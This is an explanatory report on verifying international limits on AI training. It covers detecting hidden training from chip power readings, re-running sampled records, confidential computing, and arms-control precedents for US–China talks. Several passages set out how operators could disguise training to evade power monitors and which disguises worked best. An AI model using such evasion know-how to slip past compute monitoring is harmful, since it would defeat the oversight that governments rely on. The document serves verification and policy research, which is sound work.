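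The verifier can narrow the gap by rerunning the declared work on its own chips and measuring the energy used. This would lower the limit from 116 units to about 34, but only if the verifier also knew the original chips' operating speed, which affects the energy per operation. No method of checking that speed is ready to use, and without one the limit would stay near 100. The limit could fall to about 6 with further assumptions, including that the hidden work resembled real language-model computing. All these figures come from tests on A100s, and the calculation does not yet extend to a whole data centre.

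### Recognising training by its rhythm

During training, chips repeatedly process some data, calculate how the model's settings should change, and change them. In ordinary use, they only process data. When many chips train a model together, they repeat the training cycle about once a second, and their power use falls each time they exchange results. A suitable meter can detect this rhythm.

Researchers have tried to infer what chips are computing from their power use and other readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) mentions two studies from 2025. Latif and colleagues measured the power patterns of training on servers with eight H100s, and Arefin and Serwadda inferred a chip's activity from the power at a computer's USB and HDMI ports. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including temperature, power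 and memory use. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine models of chip and taught a program to distinguish training from other work.

An operator that controls the chip's software could falsify those readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 chip and measured the current ten million times a second. A verifier could own such a probe, but someone would have to install and guard it.

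Both programs learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so the verifier did not need to guess how an operator might cheat. For a whole building, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre's power use and followed the rhythm of training as it sped up and slowed down. This method would need a meter that took at least two readings a second.

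| Experiment | Hardware and work | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine models of chip; training, ordinary use and non-AI work | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% detected for the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200; 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
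| Kimpson | One H200; one small language model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre; training and ordinary use | At least 96% of training detected in five minutes | 87% detected within a day for the hardest disguise |

These error rates would matter more in a large data centre than in an experiment. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly identified other work as training about 3% of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300 chips at each check of a site with 10,000 chips doing only permitted work. Kimpson's test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which would amount to about 27,000 a day across 10,000 separately monitored chips. The chip was idle for most of that test, which included only about half an hour of permitted language-model work.

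Combining readings over time can reduce false alarms. In the simulated data centre, a 1% false-alarm rate in each five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a test that accumulated evidence across the day, which cut false alarms to about one or two in every thousand days when the operator complied. They calibrated the test on simulated power readings, so a real data centre might produce more false alarms.

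An alarm does not prove that the chips are training an AI model, because other repetitive work can have a similar rhythm. Kimpson's monitor also responds to any undeclared work, including a physics simulation that the agreement allows. The monitor would suit an agreement that required operators to declare everything they ran, because any alarm would then indicate a possible breach.

### What happens when the operator cheats?

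Rahman and Tajdari tested their program over five rounds, each time inventing new disguises and then retraining it to recognise them. After retraining, it detected every disguise it had seen. It did worse on unfamiliar ones, especially when the person designing them knew how the program worked. Gargiulo and Kulp had a similar difficulty with their fourth disguise, which mixed a limited form of training with ordinary use. Adding a test for the moment when a model changes its settings raised detection of that disguise to at least 98%. But a state could develop its disguises in secret, and the verifier would then have no examples to learn from.

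Kimpson's perfect detection record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hidden training was not adapted to evade the monitor. Kimpson also found that if the recordings of permitted work left out a permitted task, the monitor usually raised alarms when that task ran, so the verifier would notice the mistake. But if the operator had secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could miss later training. A verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording and then test the monitor with work known to be forbidden.

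Disguises also make training less efficient. The ones Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed it by 28% to 69%. In the data-centre simulation, the most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle. When Kimpson and colleagues tried this on a very small model, the model needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. If that held for large models, 90 days of disguised training at the 100-megawatt site with H100s would be equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations of ordinary training. The extra expense might deter a company but not a state that wanted the model badly enough.

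Watching for longer would not necessarily expose it either. In about one in eight of the simulated runs with this disguise, the evidence did not build up over time, so the test would probably never have raised an alarm. Equipment that smooths a site's power use could also hide the rhythm. Data centres may install such equipment to help the grid, so its presence would not show bad intent. The verifier could put a second meter between the equipment and the chips to measure their power use before it is smoothed.

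Researchers at MIRI disagree about how far to trust these methods. Scher and Thiergart, who assume the opponent is a well-resourced state, judged in 2024 that identifying work from power use would probably be difficult. They thought it might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code, which would provide correctly labelled examples. Kimpson's experiment supports that idea but also shows that the method depends heavily on those examples being genuine. Rahman, also at MIRI, and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage, particularly when training uses many chips. Their program detected at least 99.6% of disguised training across several chips, partly because the chips had to exchange data. But their conclusion assumes that the operator cannot falsify the readings, and no one has yet built the hardware to guarantee this.

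Network traffic may be more useful if the agreement restricts it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests classifying work with measurements from network switches as well as chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter option, in which a group of, say, 128 chips can communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the world. Answers to users' questions could still get out because they are short pieces of text, but training across many groups would become impractical because it requires much larger transfers. The verifier would then check the capacity of the connections, which is easier than identifying the work that passes through them.

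### Sealed records and re-run samples

A more direct method is to examine the code, data and models that the chips used. The operator keeps this material and gives the verifier cryptographic commitments to it, like the nightly hash of the robot registry. The verifier later chooses some records at random. A computer trusted by both sides then checks that those records match the commitments, reruns the recorded work and compares the results.

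During training, the operator can save a series of snapshots of the model. The trusted computer starts from one snapshot, repeats the training that followed, and checks whether it arrives at the next snapshot. A small difference may be innocent, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs. The parties would have to agree in advance how much difference to allow.

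Suppose the 100-megawatt site divides its 90 days of work into a million equal records. As with the robots, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false record if 1% were false. Repeating the work in those 300 records would take only 0.03% of the original computing, or about 21 H100s running for 90 days. The trusted facility could therefore be much smaller than the site it was checking, although it might briefly need more than 21 chips to repeat work that originally ran on thousands.

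This sample would test only the work the operator recorded. To look for unrecorded work, the verifier can use what *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls "compute accounting". The operator proves what its chips did and shows that this work adds up to the site's whole capacity, leaving too little for a forbidden training run.

At 100% utilisation, the site's 71,000 H100s could perform 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need 18% of that capacity, so the verifier would have to account for more than 82% of the chips' time to rule one out. If it accounted for 95%, the chips could perform at most 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations in the remaining time. But four such sites could together exceed 10²⁶ operations in their unexplained time, so the verifier would need to add up this time across the country. It would also need to know which chips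 were idle. A power meter could help with this even if it could not identify what the chips were computing.

### Verifiable confidential computing

Sending these records to a foreign inspector would reveal some of the prover's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose "verifiable confidential computing", which would ideally let a state prove that all its computing had followed the rules without revealing anything else. No real system would be perfect, but they describe how one might come close:

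1. Both states inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously, so that neither can alter it unnoticed.
2. As the prover's chips work, trusted hardware produces commitments to the data they use, including the code and the models. The verifier receives the commitments, while the data stay with the prover.
3. The prover later sends selected data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that the two states have built and secured together.
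4. The neutral data centre checks that the data match the earlier commitments. If the prover has substituted a different model, they will not match.
5. The verifier supplies its own tests, which can also stay secret, and the neutral data centre runs them on the prover's data.
6. The data centre releases only the agreed results, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit.

The trusted hardware in step 2 could be the AI chips themselves, since some advanced chips already offer confidential computing, which can also prove which code is running. Or the states could install new network devices that produce commitments to all the traffic between chips. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, since a flaw in the chips need not affect the network devices.

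The scheme tests the prover's real data because many rules concern things that a power reading could not reveal. A meter might suggest that a site was training a model, but the real data could show which model it was, what it learned from and whether it later passed a required safety test. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that even an accurate total of training operations would provide little evidence of compliance with such rules. An agreement might let companies run only approved models, or forbid using the models for fraud, and a company could break either rule without changing the total.

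Checking records of the work a chip has done requires less guesswork about how forbidden work might be disguised. A program that classifies power readings has to separate forbidden work from everything that resembles it, while a verifier with complete and genuine records can apply the rule to the work itself. Most of the difficulty is then in making sure the records are complete and genuine.

Nvidia did not design the confidential computing on its Hopper chips, such as the H100, to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Harack and colleagues warn that a state with strong cyber capabilities might find other flaws. The network devices might need only months of focused work, but nobody yet knows how much they would cost or how hard they would be to deploy widely. The neutral data centre would be an attractive target because it would hold secrets from both sides.

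Cankaya, who also works at MIRI, would keep the prover's data on the prover's own site, even when the data is encrypted. Devices on the network would produce the commitments, and a random sample would be examined in a sealed-off testing area at the site. Simple pieces of equipment from different suppliers would repeat each other's calculations, so neither state would have to trust a complicated foreign chip. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

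Technical faults would create a political problem for either design. A record might fail to match its commitment because somebody cheated, a component failed or the testing software had a bug. The agreement might soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, but cheating would become safer if it accepted every claim of a fault. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn how often it fails, and agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed investigations.

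### Combining six layers

Baker and colleagues group these tools into six layers of verification. If fully developed, each layer could check compliance on its own, and several together would compensate for each other's weaknesses.

| Layer | What it could contribute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Detailed records of each chip's work | Trusting the suppliers, and replacing insecure chips |
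| Network taps | Evidence that data exchanged between chips match the declared work | Designing the taps and analysing the traffic |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check that re-run work accounts for the site's total computing | Recognising false records, and building trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Protecting staff from their own government |
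| Interviews | Contradictions between different accounts | Recognising people who lie well |
| National intelligence | Information about hidden sites and false declarations | Convincing other states that it is accurate |

The chip features and network taps provide evidence about the computation itself. The third layer is partly direct, because it repeats a sample of the work, and partly indirect, because it uses sensors to estimate the total. The other three layers rely mainly on people and could start with much less preparation, but they could rarely show exactly what a particular chip had computed.

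At the 100-megawatt site, the verifier could use chip records and re-run samples to check the declared work, and meters and network taps to find work missing from the records. An engineer might then explain a discrepancy that the instruments could only detect, or report a second site that had no instruments. Combining these methods would help less if the prover controlled both the guards and the people available for interview.

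In 2025 Baker and colleagues expected the technical layers to remain possible to evade until researchers made substantial progress. The unsolved problems they listed included developing suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and confirming that a cluster had run only its declared work. The 2026 experiments made progress on sensors, but they used single chips, small groups of chips or simulations. None combined a trusted meter with re-run records across a working data centre.

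Other prototypes have tested models without exposing them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system that runs safety tests inside secure hardware, so that a developer and an auditor can each protect their data from the other. Users can also confirm that the model they are using is the one that passed. OpenMined, a non-profit, has piloted a related approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Lawfare, a law and security publication, argues that this approach could be used at scale today.

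That may be true for a developer that wants an outsider to test a particular model. A rival state would be harder to verify because it could submit a compliant model for testing and train a forbidden one on other chips in the same building. The verifier would still have to account for those chips.

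## When will states accept direct checks, and when only indirect ones?

A state usually prefers direct checks when verifying another state's compliance because, as Harack and colleagues point out, they provide more reliable information. When proving its own compliance, it usually prefers indirect checks, because its own regulator can confirm compliance without passing on the secrets it sees. In past arms control, states that could not agree on which kind to use often signed nothing, or signed a treaty that left out anything that required inspectors to verify.

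### Enough transparency, but not too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. Two rivals that each build 1,000 missiles may be no safer than if each had built 100, and they have spent far more, so both should want a deal. But each state needs to see enough to detect cheating in time to respond. The same information may help it attack the other, and it cannot credibly promise never to use what it has learned.

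A deal is therefore possible only if:

least transparency that reassures the verifier ≤ most transparency that is safe for the prover

If the left side is larger, no level of transparency works. Both states may prefer the deal to an arms race and intend to keep it, but they still cannot agree on how to verify it.

An invented example shows how this affects the choice between direct and indirect checks. Suppose that an agreement on data centres is worth 10 points to the prover, which will accept any form of access that costs it less than that in exposed secrets:

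| Access | Chance of detecting a violation | Cost to the prover |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the prover's regulator | 20% | 1 |
| Escorted visits to agreed rooms | 50% | 6 |
| Free access to the whole site | 80% | 15 |

A verifier that needs a 40% chance of detecting a violation can accept escorted visits, but one that needs a 70% chance must have free access, which the prover will refuse. If the site also does military work and the prover would lose 12 points from a visit instead of 6, it will accept only the regulator's reports.

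The verifier may then reject the agreement, because a prover's refusal of direct checks does not make indirect ones good enough. Under the deterrence condition for the chip buyer, a 20% chance of detection deters cheating only if the penalty is more than four times the gain from cheating. Indirect checks are therefore most likely to satisfy a verifier that can punish violations heavily, would suffer little harm from a violation, or can add its own intelligence to the reports.

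Coe and Vaynman found evidence of the tradeoff in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40% of all arming worldwide over two centuries. That share makes the cases important, but it does not show that the tradeoff would be the main obstacle in a new field such as AI.

Talks on banning nuclear tests show how a small disagreement over access can change a treaty. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year in early 1963, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were sometimes necessary because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The two sides disagreed on other points too, and the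 treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive verification.

The gap between the two sides also depends on the technology. Daley cites work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, so satellite images can show most of what a verifier needs. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the surrounding factory may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. AI data centres fall between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve a company's customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

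### Inspectors at the missile plant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals can accept direct inspection. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah.

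The Votkinsk plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much the same from outside. American inspectors watched the gate and could patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the workshops. They could measure vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, X-ray miss
iles inside their canisters, and have up to eight canisters opened each year. This was direct verification, because the inspectors examined the missiles themselves, but it revealed little about how the plant made them.

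Several things made the treaty easier to accept. Because the ban was complete, even one forbidden missile was a violation, so inspectors did not have to keep a running count. Both countries also kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, and nothing an inspector learned at the gate would have made a surprise attack safe. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. But Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West, and one case is not enough to tell how much each factor mattered.

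The United States initially called for inspections almost anywhere and at any time, which the Soviet Union seemed certain to refuse. When the Soviet Union became more willing during the negotiations, American agencies and defence companies began to worry about Soviet inspectors at their own sites, and the United States reduced its demands. A state that calls for direct checks may not have considered what it would be like to be inspected itself.

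The inspections also had limits. They ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Even if inspectors had still been at Votkinsk, they would probably not have seen the missile, because a different manufacturer had developed it.

Harack and colleagues conclude from the treaty that states should avoid putting AI data centres beside advanced weapons or the factories that make them. An inspector who comes to count chips would then be less likely to learn about the weapons, and the prover would have less reason to refuse the visit. A government can keep the sites apart at little cost when it is choosing where to build, but separating them after construction is expensive.

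### Weapons that states review themselves

AI-enabled weapons are at the opposite extreme. States generally decide for themselves what the rules on these weapons mean and whether their own weapons comply, and other states see almost none of the details. Harack and colleagues call this verification "extremely indirect" and weak.

The main existing procedure is the national weapons review. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States has not ratified the protocol but carries out its own legal reviews. A government chooses its own reviewers and does not have to publish their findings.

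Governments that defend national reviews, including the United States in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, argue that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons and that states should focus on applying them well. A government's own lawyers and engineers can see classified designs and test results that it would never show a foreigner. They can also demand changes while a weapon is still in development and review it again after a major update. These are good reasons to have national reviews, but if the reviews are not public, a rival has little reason to believe the results because it cannot tell a careful review from a careless one.

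A direct check would be much harder. Suppose two states agree that a human must approve every strike by an armed drone. Harack and colleagues consider having an inspector examine the hardware to confirm that the AI cannot fire the weapon by itself. The inspector would learn a lot about the drone that has nothing to do with the agreement, and would have to repeat the check in some form on every drone of that type. Even then, the owner could have a computer at headquarters send the "human" approval automatically, although the drone would then depend on a radio link that an enemy could jam.

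Another problem is that the owner can change a drone's software after the inspector leaves. In theory, each drone could produce a digital fingerprint of the model it was running, which an inspector could compare with the fingerprint of an approved model. Harack and colleagues consider the necessary hardware speculative and estimate it would take several years to develop, if it is possible at all. Locking one model into the drone permanently would be more secure, but armed forces update their software often and would be reluctant to give that up.

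A state could instead show that a drone cannot operate fully autonomously, for example because it has too little computing power or memory. This partly avoids the software problem, since an update cannot add a processor. But the verifier would need to know how much computing power full autonomy requires, and more efficient models could lower that amount after the inspection.

In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That involvement would be difficult to verify even with full access to the weapons. An inspector might find an approval button on every console without learning whether officers think before they press it. Records of how long each decision took would be better evidence, but they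 would also show an enemy how quickly the force could react.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse, so better instruments may not settle the dispute by letting verifiers see more while provers reveal less. The argument concerns a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size, and a joint body compares records of chip use with chip inventories.

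Even if individual records seem harmless, a verifier could use a long series of them to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, especially if an AI system combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. The prover also has to consider what a future system might infer from records that the verifier has kept. It therefore supplies less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which makes the prover more worried about spying.

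Daley takes the political part of this cycle from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the test-ban debates, scientists showed that a large underground cavity could muffle a nuclear explosion, but nobody knew how easily a country could use one without being detected. Opponents assumed it would be easy and called the ban unverifiable, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of being caught. Better seismographs could narrow that disagreement but could not determine how much risk was acceptable.

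The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that AI monitoring would have this effect, and it does not apply equally to every improvement. A more sensitive power meter reveals more about everything the site does, whereas a cryptographic proof could reveal only that a training run stayed below a limit. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues from a Chinese perspective for methods like the latter, which can prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or data. Daley replies that such a proof is only as good as its assumptions and cannot settle how much remaining risk a government should accept.

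Daley's main proposal is "filterability", which requires the monitoring system itself to separate evidence of compliance from all other information and to let the prover check what the verifier has collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks. No one knows whether this would work across a whole agreement, against a state trying to extract secrets.

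Shih and colleagues, who are American, British and Chinese researchers, are more concerned with finding methods that both the United States and China could accept. Their November 2026 paper looks at how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. It then discusses three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Each can be direct or indirect. Oversight could come from a foreign inspector or a domestic regulator. A proof could concern a training run or only a company's report about it, and equipment in a data centre could record the computing or just the electricity. Washington and Beijing could therefore endorse all three approaches and still disagree about what the verifier could examine.

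The paper also recommends developing verification methods in ways that both countries trust. That could prevent one source of suspicion, since a prover may reject a good instrument that its rival designed alone. But some of the methods are far from ready, and the paper says that finding acceptable arrangements will require more testing and work with governments and companies.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

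The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI safety when their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, after a summit in Washington, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

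Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before release (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, which Ng describes as major in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

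The incident channel would give each government only what the other chose to report. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A warning could still be very valuable in an emergency, since a government would rarely invent an embarrassing accident, but silence would be weak evidence that nothing had happened. Harack and colleagues give the example of the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, under which states have failed to report consistently during major health emergencies.

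Even indirect verification would require institutions that neither the United States nor China has fully built. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which officials who understand advanced models have little power over them, while those with power cannot evaluate them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary arrangements with companies but cannot stop a release. China has not clearly empowered any body to evaluate the risks of advanced AI. A foreign verifier that wanted to rely on either country's regulator would first have to determine which agency fills that role.

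The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, led mostly by diplomats and White House staff, but the talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society expects the new talks between them to take at least one or two years and to produce several limited arrangements instead of a single treaty, probably starting with cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

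American experts disagree about how much to attempt with China. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with tighter export controls. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favours "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic. If each country adopted safety measures for its own benefit, neither would need much proof that the other had done the same. A limit on training would require more proof, because a country that complied alone could fall behind.

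IFP, an American think tank, wants the two governments to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures now, which would commit neither side to a limit. The preparation would be useful even if McGuire is right about Beijing's present intentions, because those intentions could change faster than engineers can build and test the equipment. The work would still need some safeguards, because when the two sides test monitoring equipment together, each also learns how to evade it.

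### Neutral ground

One compromise is to move the sensitive part of the check to a place that neither side controls, such as the neutral data centre used in verifiable confidential computing. Harack and colleagues suggest putting this data centre in a third country and letting nothing enter or leave unless both states agree. The tests could be direct, because they would examine the regulated models or records, but foreign inspectors would not have to enter the prover's laboratories.

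States could also do some of their ordinary AI work at neutral sites. The data would then not need to be moved for testing, and a state that left the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed abroad. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move more of their computing to neutral sites in step, so that both would gradually have more to lose by leaving.

The main objection is that nobody has shown how to secure such a building against the world's best intelligence agencies. Cutting it off from outside networks would help keep secrets in but make it harder for the two governments to monitor it remotely for tampering. The host country could also seize the site, so each side might insist on the right to wipe or destroy the computers. A prover that expected to fail a test could then destroy the evidence and claim it had feared an attack. Checks at a neutral site would also miss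 any work the prover did not send there.

### Disclosure after a delay

Secrets often become less valuable with time, so a prover might agree to reveal later what it will not reveal now. As events happened, the prover would give the verifier cryptographic commitments to its records, which would prevent the prover from rewriting them. It would then open the records after an agreed period. Harack and colleagues discuss this for AI-enabled weapons. A drone could record its decisions during a war, and a neutral body could examine the records after the war ended. Commanders who knew the records would be examined might be more careful to obey the rules.

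Delaying access to records works much less well for a limit on training. If a forbidden run takes 90 days and the records open a year after it starts, the verifier learns of the run about nine months after the model is finished. By then the owner may have copied the model, used it or trained a better one. Daley similarly argues that any system that detects a run only after the model exists provides information but no warning.

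The prover may also leave the agreement just before the records open, or claim that it has lost them. The agreement could treat missing records as a violation, but a state could lose records through no fault of its own, for example if its drone were shot down at sea before sending copies home. Some records would also still be sensitive when they opened, since an air force that flies the same drone for 20 years will not want to publish its tactics after two years.

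### Foreign experts

Under peer certification, states send groups of experts to examine one another, as they already do to combat money laundering. These experts may understand the technology better than permanent international staff, and each country knows that it will be examined too. Harack and colleagues also mention having a third state do the analysis, which could suit rivals that would not admit each other's citizens.

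Microsoft and Huawei have already let governments examine sensitive source code in tightly controlled rooms. The oversight board for Huawei's centre in Britain repeatedly said that it could give only limited assurance about the risks, and reviewers there had trouble confirming that the code they read matched the software installed in British networks. An expert reading an AI model's code could have the same difficulty.

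Experts also remember what they see, and a government cannot wipe their memories as it can wipe a computer after a test. Harack and colleagues suggest that an assessor might report only a yes or no on each question, and might accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for some years afterwards. They add that assessors in an extreme dispute might have to live in isolation for years, but consider this unworkable in most cases. Fewer qualified people would take the job as the material became more secret.

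Reciprocity can make experts lenient as well as careful. If Chinese experts report a minor failure in an American laboratory, American experts may look harder for one in China, and both governments may prefer that neither team finds anything. Experts from a third state would have less reason to be lenient, but most countries either have too few AI experts or depend on the United States or China for chips, trade or defence.

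### Starting with indirect checks

States could also begin with indirect checks and add direct ones later. The buyer of the 10,000 chips might provide its regulator's reports and timed replies from the chips in the first year, admit inspectors in the second and allow tests of computing records in the fourth. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose reaching a much more ambitious agreement in stages, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the most dangerous AI development. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

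Checks will have to be introduced in stages because the equipment does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a stronger system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense work. If states waited until everything was ready, they would have no checks in the meantime.

A state could cheat while the checks are weak. A buyer that planned to resell chips would resell them in the first year, and a developer could finish a forbidden model before the first inspector arrived. Later inspections might still find the missing chips but could not undo the model's training.

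It is also unclear what should trigger the next stage. If states add direct checks as trust grows, they will have the least evidence when they are most suspicious. Indirect checks may not build much trust, since if a regulator would never expose its own government, ten years of clean reports are no more reassuring than one year of them. If states add direct checks as AI becomes more dangerous, they will be asking for access just as the secrets in the data centres become more valuable. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the prover might then refuse what it would have accepted earlier.

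States could reduce this problem by agreeing at the start on the later inspections and their fixed dates, and by installing the equipment before anyone needs it. A government could still refuse when the date came, but its refusal would be a clear violation instead of a failed negotiation. The INF Treaty put the most intrusive period first, allowing each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.
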